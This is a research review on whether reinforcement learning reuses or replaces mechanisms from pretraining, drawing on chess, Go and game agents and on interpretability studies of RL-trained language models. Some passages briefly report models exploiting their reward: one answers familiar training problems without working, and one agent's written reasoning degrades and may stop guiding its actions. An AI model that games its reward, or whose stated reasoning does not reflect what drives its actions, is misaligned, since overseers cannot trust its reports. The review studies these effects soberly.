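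The agents worked in three environments. In Crafter, a survival game, they gathered materials and made tools. In WebShop, they searched an online shop for a product that met a request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, they carried out household tasks after asking for details missing from their instructions. The 50-million-parameter models were used only in the imitation stage, while the agents trained with RL had between 5 and 12.6 million parameters.

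After RL, some of these agents outperformed the models they had imitated. On new Alfworld-Dialogue tasks, a 5-million-parameter agent succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% for its teacher. In a visual version of Crafter, an agent averaged 8.96 of the game's 22 achievements after imitation, 18.48 after 50 million decisions of RL, and 19.19 after a billion.

The billion-decision run supplied more than 200 times as many decisions through RL as the roughly 4.4 million examples used for imitation. This makes its agent a good place to look for evidence that a large amount of RL can displace mechanisms learned by imitation. However, imitation continued during the run, because a penalty kept the agent's language close to that of the imitation-trained version throughout and training regularly returned to the teacher's responses. Sorokin and colleagues did not examine the agents' internal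 mechanisms.

They did run RL without these constraints in the text version of Crafter, and the agent's writing became more repetitive. In each response, the agent was supposed to give its reasoning, then a label, then an action. Before RL, it never repeated the label on 64 test prompts. After about 29 million steps of this training, it repeated the label in 72% of its responses, and the share of duplicated four-word sequences in its reasoning had risen from 0.6% to 20%. It was also earning more achievements than before. An agent trained with the constraints repeated the label in only 3% of responses, but it had trained for about half as many steps, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

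The agent's play improved while its writing got worse, as expected if the reward depended only on its actions. The agent may have stopped using its written reasoning to choose actions, or it may never have relied on it much. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text and checking whether the actions change would help distinguish these possibilities.

### The same concepts from different training

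McGrath and colleagues showed with AlphaZero that a network can develop human chess concepts without human data. Networks trained in several other ways contain similar concepts.

Maia is a family of chess networks that predict the moves people will play, including their mistakes. The original version (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020) was based on AlphaZero but trained on human games instead of self-play. For players rated from 1100 to 1900, every Maia model predicted moves better than any version of Leela or Stockfish that the researchers tested. *Maia-2* (2024) used one network for all skill levels, with the players' ratings as input, and probed it for concepts as McGrath and colleagues had probed AlphaZero.

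*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used this rating input to separate what Maia-2 represents from how it plays. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the network makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but plays the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The network seemed to have much the same information at low ratings as at high ones but to make less use of it.

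The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the network's weights. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and strengthened features related to the relevant concept, which raised the share to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

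This is a clear example of behaviour changing a lot while the computation underneath stays the same. If RL changed a language model in a similar way, that would count as reuse, however large the improvement. The effect looks larger here than it would in ordinary play, because Jiao and colleagues chose only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a higher rating. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* found that many concepts became easier to decode as the imitated players got stronger, so the stability in Maia-2 may not hold for every network or every way of changing its skill.

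Concepts also appear in networks that learned neither from human moves nor from their own games. Stockfish's network learns to evaluate positions and has no policy head. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* found that every concept tested was easier to decode after the network's first layer than from its input. The network had also learned piece values close to the traditional ones. But a weighted sum of the concepts from Stockfish's old hand-written formula explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The network seemed to evaluate king safety differently from the formula, and more realistically. Two systems can therefore share a broad concept such as king safety but compute it differently.

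Models trained only on written game records can learn to represent the board without ever seeing it. Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on chess games written as strings of moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that this model represented the state of the board and used it in its computations. Li and colleagues (2022) had already found something similar in a model trained on random legal games of Othello. When they edited the model's representation of the board, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. The Othello model had no human strategy to copy and no reward for winning, but tracking the pieces helps to predict which moves can come next.

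The game is the common factor in all these cases. Whether a player can capture the queen matters for predicting a human move, evaluating a position or matching the result of a search, so training for any of these goals can lead a network to represent that information. This helps explain why Tomlin and colleagues found nearly the same Go terms easy to decode from a network trained by imitation and a self-taught one.

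Their two networks differed in design and input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) makes such differences easier to avoid in chess, because it uses one transformer design for both Maia-3, a model trained on human games, and a model trained on Leela's self-play games. The paper reports features in Maia-3 for tactics such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that shields a more valuable one), but does not compare them with the Leela model's features. Such a comparison would show more directly how much the source of the games matters, although the Leela model learned from the results of another network's search and did no RL of its own.

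### Why similar features leave the question open

This convergence limits what a probe can reveal about a network trained on human games and then with RL. If the network still represents whether a group of stones in Go is alive, it may have kept that representation from the human games or built a new one during RL because it helps to win. The more likely every network is to learn a concept by playing the game, the less the concept's presence reveals about its origin.

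Differences between the features of human-trained and self-taught networks are also hard to interpret. They don't show how the human-trained network would have changed if its training had continued with RL. Some may not even come from the human data, since AlphaZero runs that differ only in their random starting weights can develop different preferences.

A better test would follow one network through both stages:

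1. Train a network to imitate human games and save a copy.
2. Use causal interventions to find activations that the network needs for some ability, such as judging whether a group is alive.
3. Continue training with RL and save many checkpoints.
4. At each checkpoint, disable the original activations and measure how much the ability suffers, compared with disabling the same number of random ones.
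5. Give the same RL to an identical network with random weights, and repeat both runs several times.

The extra damage in step 4 would persist if RL reused what the network learned from human data, and disappear if RL replaced it. The runs from random weights would show what RL builds without initial training on human data. If runs with and without that training reached the same ability but failed on different rare positions, the human data would probably have had a lasting influence.

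The direction that represents a concept in the activations would give further evidence of whether the network inherited it. Training can assign the same information to different channels in different networks, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to store a concept in the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, and for two random directions in a space of 256 dimensions it is typically within about 0.06 of zero. If the direction for living groups still had a similarity of 0.8 to its original after a long period of RL, the network would almost certainly have inherited it rather than arrived at it by chance.

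A low similarity would be harder to interpret, because a direction can rotate gradually during training while the network keeps using the same mechanism. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between consecutive checkpoints corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees. Eleven such turns the same way would leave the direction almost at right angles to where it started. Researchers would therefore need closely spaced checkpoints and would have to update the intervention as the direction moved.

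The layer where a computation happens can change without any learning. *Increasing Skill Level* tested this in Maia-3 by disabling each attention head in turn at different rating settings. For knight forks, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the heads that mattered by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network. The weights were the same at every rating, so the network was only using its existing parts differently. A researcher who saw the same shift after RL could easily mistake it for a new mechanism.

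No published study appears to have compared the internals of a network trained on human data before RL with those of a network given the same RL from random weights. Go and chess are the obvious games for this comparison because self-play works from random weights in both. StarCraft would be a poor choice because AlphaStar learned so little without human data that there would be hardly any developed mechanisms to compare. Language would be an even worse choice for the same reason.

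## What reinforcement learning changes in a pretrained language model

A language model learns from so much text that researchers can rarely tell which of its abilities came from pretraining and which from RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training small language models only on chess. The models learned first from human games and then through RL, and the researchers varied the amount of each. No other controlled study comes as close to testing whether starting from human data still matters as the amount of RL increases.

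### Chess models trained like language models

The models read and write chess moves as tokens. Each move takes four: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. The whole vocabulary has 81 tokens. Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in human games from Lichess, a free chess server. Shen and colleagues trained ten sizes of model, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
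2. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from worked examples. Each example listed several possible continuations of a puzzle, which a pretrained model had suggested, and then gave the best of them. This taught the models to write out lines of play before choosing a move.
3. In RL, the models made eight attempts at each puzzle. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

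RL takes a lot of compute, so the main experiments used only four model sizes, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Starting RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining gave 36 combinations of size and pretraining. The test set had 1,480 new puzzles in five levels of difficulty. The overall scores leave out the hardest level because the models rarely solved its puzzles.

RL improved pass@1 in every run, but the best split of compute between pretraining and RL depended on the total. The 20-million-parameter model did best with about 5% of compute going to RL when the total was small, and 32% when it was large. When the total is small, extra RL can't make up for weak pretraining. As the total grows, more pretraining helps less and less, and RL becomes the better use of additional compute. In the larger models, however, RL left pass@16 almost flat and sometimes lowered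 it slightly, so more pretraining was often the better way to improve it.

### A law that joins pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues summarise the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt after RL. L is the pretraining loss on human games the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C is the compute spent on RL, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOPs.

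The first term, f(L), is the score that a model reaches with the reference amount of RL. For puzzles of medium difficulty, the fitted version is roughly

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L)

A model with a loss of 0.55 would score about 0.14, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 0.24. So a slightly better prediction of human moves goes with a much higher score after RL. The second term describes how the score rises with RL compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds g(N, T) to the score, and g is larger for models with more parameters and especially for those pretrained on more tokens. If g were 0.04, the model with a loss of 0.50 would score 0.20 with 10¹⁹ FLOPs of RL and 0.24 with 10²⁰.

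The formula predicted the results of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about 0.02. When Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of the largest model, the error on those runs rose to 0.048, so predictions for bigger models are less reliable. The straight line also only approximates part of an S-shaped curve, which must eventually level off.

Pretraining loss became a better predictor of the results as RL compute grew, whereas it should have become a worse one if RL were gradually erasing the influence of the human games. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL to −0.99 at 10²⁰. Some runs of the 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough to estimate where the S-curve would level off. These ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ones.

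Some of these runs probably used more compute for RL than for pretraining. Shen and colleagues count 6 FLOPs per parameter for each pretraining token and 10 for each RL token: two to generate it, two to compare it with a reference model, and six to update the weights. A run of 1,000 RL steps produces about 2 million answers. If these average 500 tokens, RL takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the smallest model in the sweep, while the smallest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Pretraining apparently kept its influence even where RL used more compute.

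Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on worked solutions and trained it with up to 3,000 steps of RL. Lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and it predicted those results more closely as RL continued.

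Part of this tightening may come from the fitted law itself. Models with more pretraining also improve faster, so extending their fitted lines to more RL compute widens the gaps between their scores without changing their order. The chess runs, unlike the mathematics runs, also included a small penalty for diverging from a reference model.

A more basic limit is that the study measures only behaviour, so its law fits two explanations of why a well-pretrained model does better after RL. RL may reuse the model's mechanisms, or the model may earn more rewards early on, which gives RL more training signal for building replacements.

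### Which moves RL makes more likely

Shen and colleagues also examined how RL changes the probability of each move. They call this a mechanism analysis, but it concerns the model's outputs and not its activations or weights.

They first tested whether RL merely sharpens the model's existing preferences. Sharpening would raise every probability to some power α and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

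π_after(m) ∝ π_before(m)^α

Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising each to the power α = 2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most likely move becomes more likely, but the order of the moves can't change. For a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps of RL, the best single value of α was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the change in the probabilities. RL sharpened the probabilities on average, but most of its effect differed from puzzle to puzzle.

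On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

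A rise from below 5% may require little new knowledge of chess, even if it looks like a discovery. Suppose a model includes the correct move in 30% of the analyses it writes but chooses it in only a tenth of those cases, which gives the move a probability of 3%. If RL teaches the model to choose the move whenever it has written it down, the probability rises to 30%. Shen and colleagues found that during RL, models became more likely to choose the best move they had considered, and also more likely to consider the correct one. The models looked at more alternatives but didn't look further ahead, and they still rarely found long solutions in full.

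The tests that revealed look-ahead inside Leela's network could show whether the chess models' internal calculations also changed. Shen and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run these tests.

### Starting RL earlier

RL can begin before pretraining is finished. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions and then applying RL. At the earliest checkpoints, however, RL failed completely with some random seeds, and the published figures cover only the runs that improved.

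RL helped less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times as large, which scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain much larger. The subject matter of the text seems to have mattered more to the gain from RL than the size of the network.

These results can be reconciled with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that RL from weak checkpoints brought limited gains. Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving, while Shen and colleagues asked how best to spend a fixed compute budget, and early RL can work well but still be a poor use of limited compute.

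Bansal and colleagues also tested six abilities unrelated to mathematics. Fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left it essentially unchanged. This is only weak evidence that RL reuses the pretrained model's existing methods, because RL could replace a model's method for arithmetic without affecting what it knows about other subjects.

### RL on human text

Other researchers apply RL to the pretraining text itself. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes a short piece of reasoning before it predicts the next token of a text. Its reward is the amount by which the reasoning improves the prediction:

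r = ln p(token | text, reasoning) − ln p(token | text)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it makes the prediction worse, the reward is negative. The method needs no program to check answers, so it can use ordinary text. Training this way on 170 million tokens raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a range of mathematics and science tests from 34.0% to 42.2%. Its score on GSM8K rose from 54.2% to 77.1%, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not change.

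*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares training in the usual separate stages with a unified method that mixes text into the RL updates. At equal total compute, the unified method did better in all three evaluations at small and large budgets. Training in separate stages was competitive mainly at medium budgets, on problems similar to the training problems.

Both methods increase the role of RL without moving away from human data. *RLP* rewards reasoning that helps predict what a person wrote, so even a very large amount of this training would keep rewarding knowledge of human text. In unified training, the mechanisms that predict text stay in use throughout RL. Neither method would give a model the freedom AlphaZero had to abandon human ways of playing, and both should make replacement of the pretrained mechanisms less likely than RL on checked answers alone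 would.

### What changes inside the network

Studies comparing language models before and after RL have mostly found small changes. The most detailed is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, through 600 steps of RL on mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. They trained a single dictionary on activations from all 13 checkpoints and measured how strongly each feature was active at each one. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would have been hard to compare, because feature 500 in one might have nothing to do with feature 500 in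 another.

Most of the change was in about ten features. It was greatest near the output, where the largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.060, compared with 0.013 in the early layers. The features that RL strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic signs, breaks between steps, and the symbols that mark the start and end of a formula. The features it weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases.

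The scoring explains much of this, because the model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and in a required format. Du and colleagues therefore measured correctness and format separately. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the activations of the pre-RL model, a kind of causal intervention known as steering.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
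|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 600 steps of RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL more than tripled the rewarded score, but the share of correct answers in any format rose by only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. Steering had nearly the same effect without any RL. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from RL, but in this test the steered model scored slightly higher than the trained one. So during the first 600 steps, RL mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find in the rewarded format.

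Showing a model a few solved examples can have a similar effect. In another of their tests, examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached through RL. On harder problems from MATH, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. The gain from examples was about 97% as large as the gain from RL on GSM8K, but only about 36% as large on MATH.

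After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format had risen to 40.8%, from 30.0% before RL, so the longer training had done more than fix the format. Du and colleagues looked for the source of such gains and found a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Disabling these features in an RL-trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while disabling a set of formatting features changed the score by less than 1 point.

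The arithmetic features already existed in the base model and were active in its occasional correct solutions, which suggests that RL reused them. But forcing them to be active in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. Their activity also fades during a solution in the base model but persists in the RL-trained model. Something in the trained model must sustain this activity, but Du and colleagues did not identify it. RL may have strengthened an existing mechanism for this or built a new one that controls the old features.

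One heavily trained model learned to answer its training problems without showing any working, which shortened its answers from 205 tokens to 9. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features remained active. RL had added a new way to earn the reward on familiar problems, but the model still used the old method on others. A test for replacement that used only the training problems would not have shown that the old method remained.

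The dictionary fails to account for about 52% of the variation in the activations, which seriously limits the method because new structure could be in the part it leaves out. Du and colleagues also designed an artificial test of whether RL can create new features, but reported no results from it. They found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests on those models were inconclusive.

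### Why RL changes less than fine-tuning

Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning support the view that RL leaves most of a model's structure in place. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) scores each feature from 0, if only the original model has it, to 1, if only the trained model has it. After supervised fine-tuning, many features scored near 1 and a fair number near 0, so fine-tuning created new features and abandoned old ones. After RL, very few features scored near 0 or 1.

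A likely reason is that in RL the model trains on its own answers. When training reinforces a token to which the model gives probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a token that the model wrote with 99% probability, but 0.9 for a token from somebody else's solution to which it gave 10%. Most tokens in a model's own answers had a high probability, so most of them change the network very little. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found a matching difference in outputs. Models trained by fine-tuning, or by copying another model, chose tokens that the base model would not have preferred much more often than RL-trained models did.

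The same paper studied how RL changes the weights. A layer's weights form a large table of numbers, and so does the change RL makes to them. The researchers kept only the best rank-1 approximation of this change and recovered much of the improvement in reasoning. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a full update can set 16 million values independently, while a rank-1 update depends on only 8,000. A rank-1 update responds to one pattern in the layer's input and shifts the output in one direction. That looks more like adjusting the strength of an existing mechanism than building a new one. Still, a network has many such tables, and simple changes to all of them could combine to form a new mechanism.

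Studies of circuits, meaning small groups of components that together perform a task, suggest the same thing. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) concludes that pretraining builds a mechanism for routing cues and post-training adjusts it. It also reviews earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning strengthened a circuit a model already used to track objects in a text, and by Zhang and colleagues, who found that RL made activations more intense and spread them over more connections. Zhang's finding would be consistent with the model using its existing parts more widely.

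By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left a pretrained ability in place but bypassed it. The model then behaved as if the ability were gone. If RL can do the same, it could leave pretrained mechanisms intact but unused. However, much of this earlier work concerns fine-tuning or preference training, so it only indirectly supports the idea that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms.

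### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether RL lets models solve new problems. In a small test by Du and colleagues, the base model could solve all 29 problems that a model got right only after RL when given up to 64 attempts, which supports Yue and colleagues' claim that base models catch up with enough attempts. But Liu and colleagues reported that long RL runs extend what a model can solve, which fits Yuan and colleagues' evidence that RL can combine old skills. Sun and colleagues observed sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point, as Qu's three regimes would suggest. In Bansal and colleagues' runs, RL raised pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) when it started from a pretraining checkpoint but lowered it when it started from a fine-tuned model. The chess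 results add another reason for flat scores, since RL can make some solutions reachable while making wrong moves harder to correct. Pass@k can't show whether RL reuses or replaces a model's mechanisms, because a model could solve the same problems by a new mechanism or new problems with its old ones.

### How much RL the largest models receive

All these studies used far less RL than the leading AI companies do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its progress over 18 months came from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,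 notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL.

These figures show how fast RL has grown, but not how large it is compared with pretraining. The clearest public case is Composer 1.5, a model from the coding company Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute on RL for this model than had gone into pretraining its base. This is one specialised model, so it doesn't establish the ratio at the largest laboratories. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training, but that total doesn't show how much was RL.

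The ratio could also fall, because pretraining is improving again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's pretraining loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. This is close to the reuse view, but it is a broad description of the field, not a finding about mechanisms.

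No published study seems to have examined the internals of a language model that received as much RL as pretraining. The main run by Du and colleagues lasted 600 steps. Even the longest mathematics runs by Shen and colleagues produced about 3 million answers of at most 4,096 tokens each, using no more than about 8% of the compute used for pretraining on 200 billion tokens. The smallest chess models probably did receive more RL than pretraining, but nobody has examined their internals.

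Researchers outside the large companies may struggle to close this gap. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that frontier post-training is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. The companies have the models, but they would also need to keep checkpoints from the whole RL run to do a before-and-after study.

### Why equal compute need not mean equal change

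Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then spends the same amount of compute on RL. By Shen and colleagues' accounting, a token takes 10 units of compute in RL and 6 in pretraining, so the RL run covers 6 trillion tokens, or 600 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. If each pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit and each token of text provides 3 bits, pretraining supplied at least 50,000 times as much information as RL.

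AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reaches a similar conclusion. Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training in RL than in pretraining. In a later post, he argues that RL scales poorly because it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the benefit of using 100 times more compute to answer questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but cautions that data on RL scaling are limited.

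The effect of RL also depends on how far training has already gone. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes progress with an S-shaped curve, which Shen and colleagues write in this form:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a model that starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.8 scores 0.50 at C_mid, about 0.75 with ten times as much compute, and about 0.79 with a hundred times as much. The last tenfold increase uses nine-tenths of the total compute and raises the score by about 0.05.

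This curve shows scores, though, and a network can keep changing after its score levels off. New and harder problems can also restart progress. If a developer keeps adding them, the later part of a long RL run could change the model more than the earlier part did, even if both parts use the same amount of compute.
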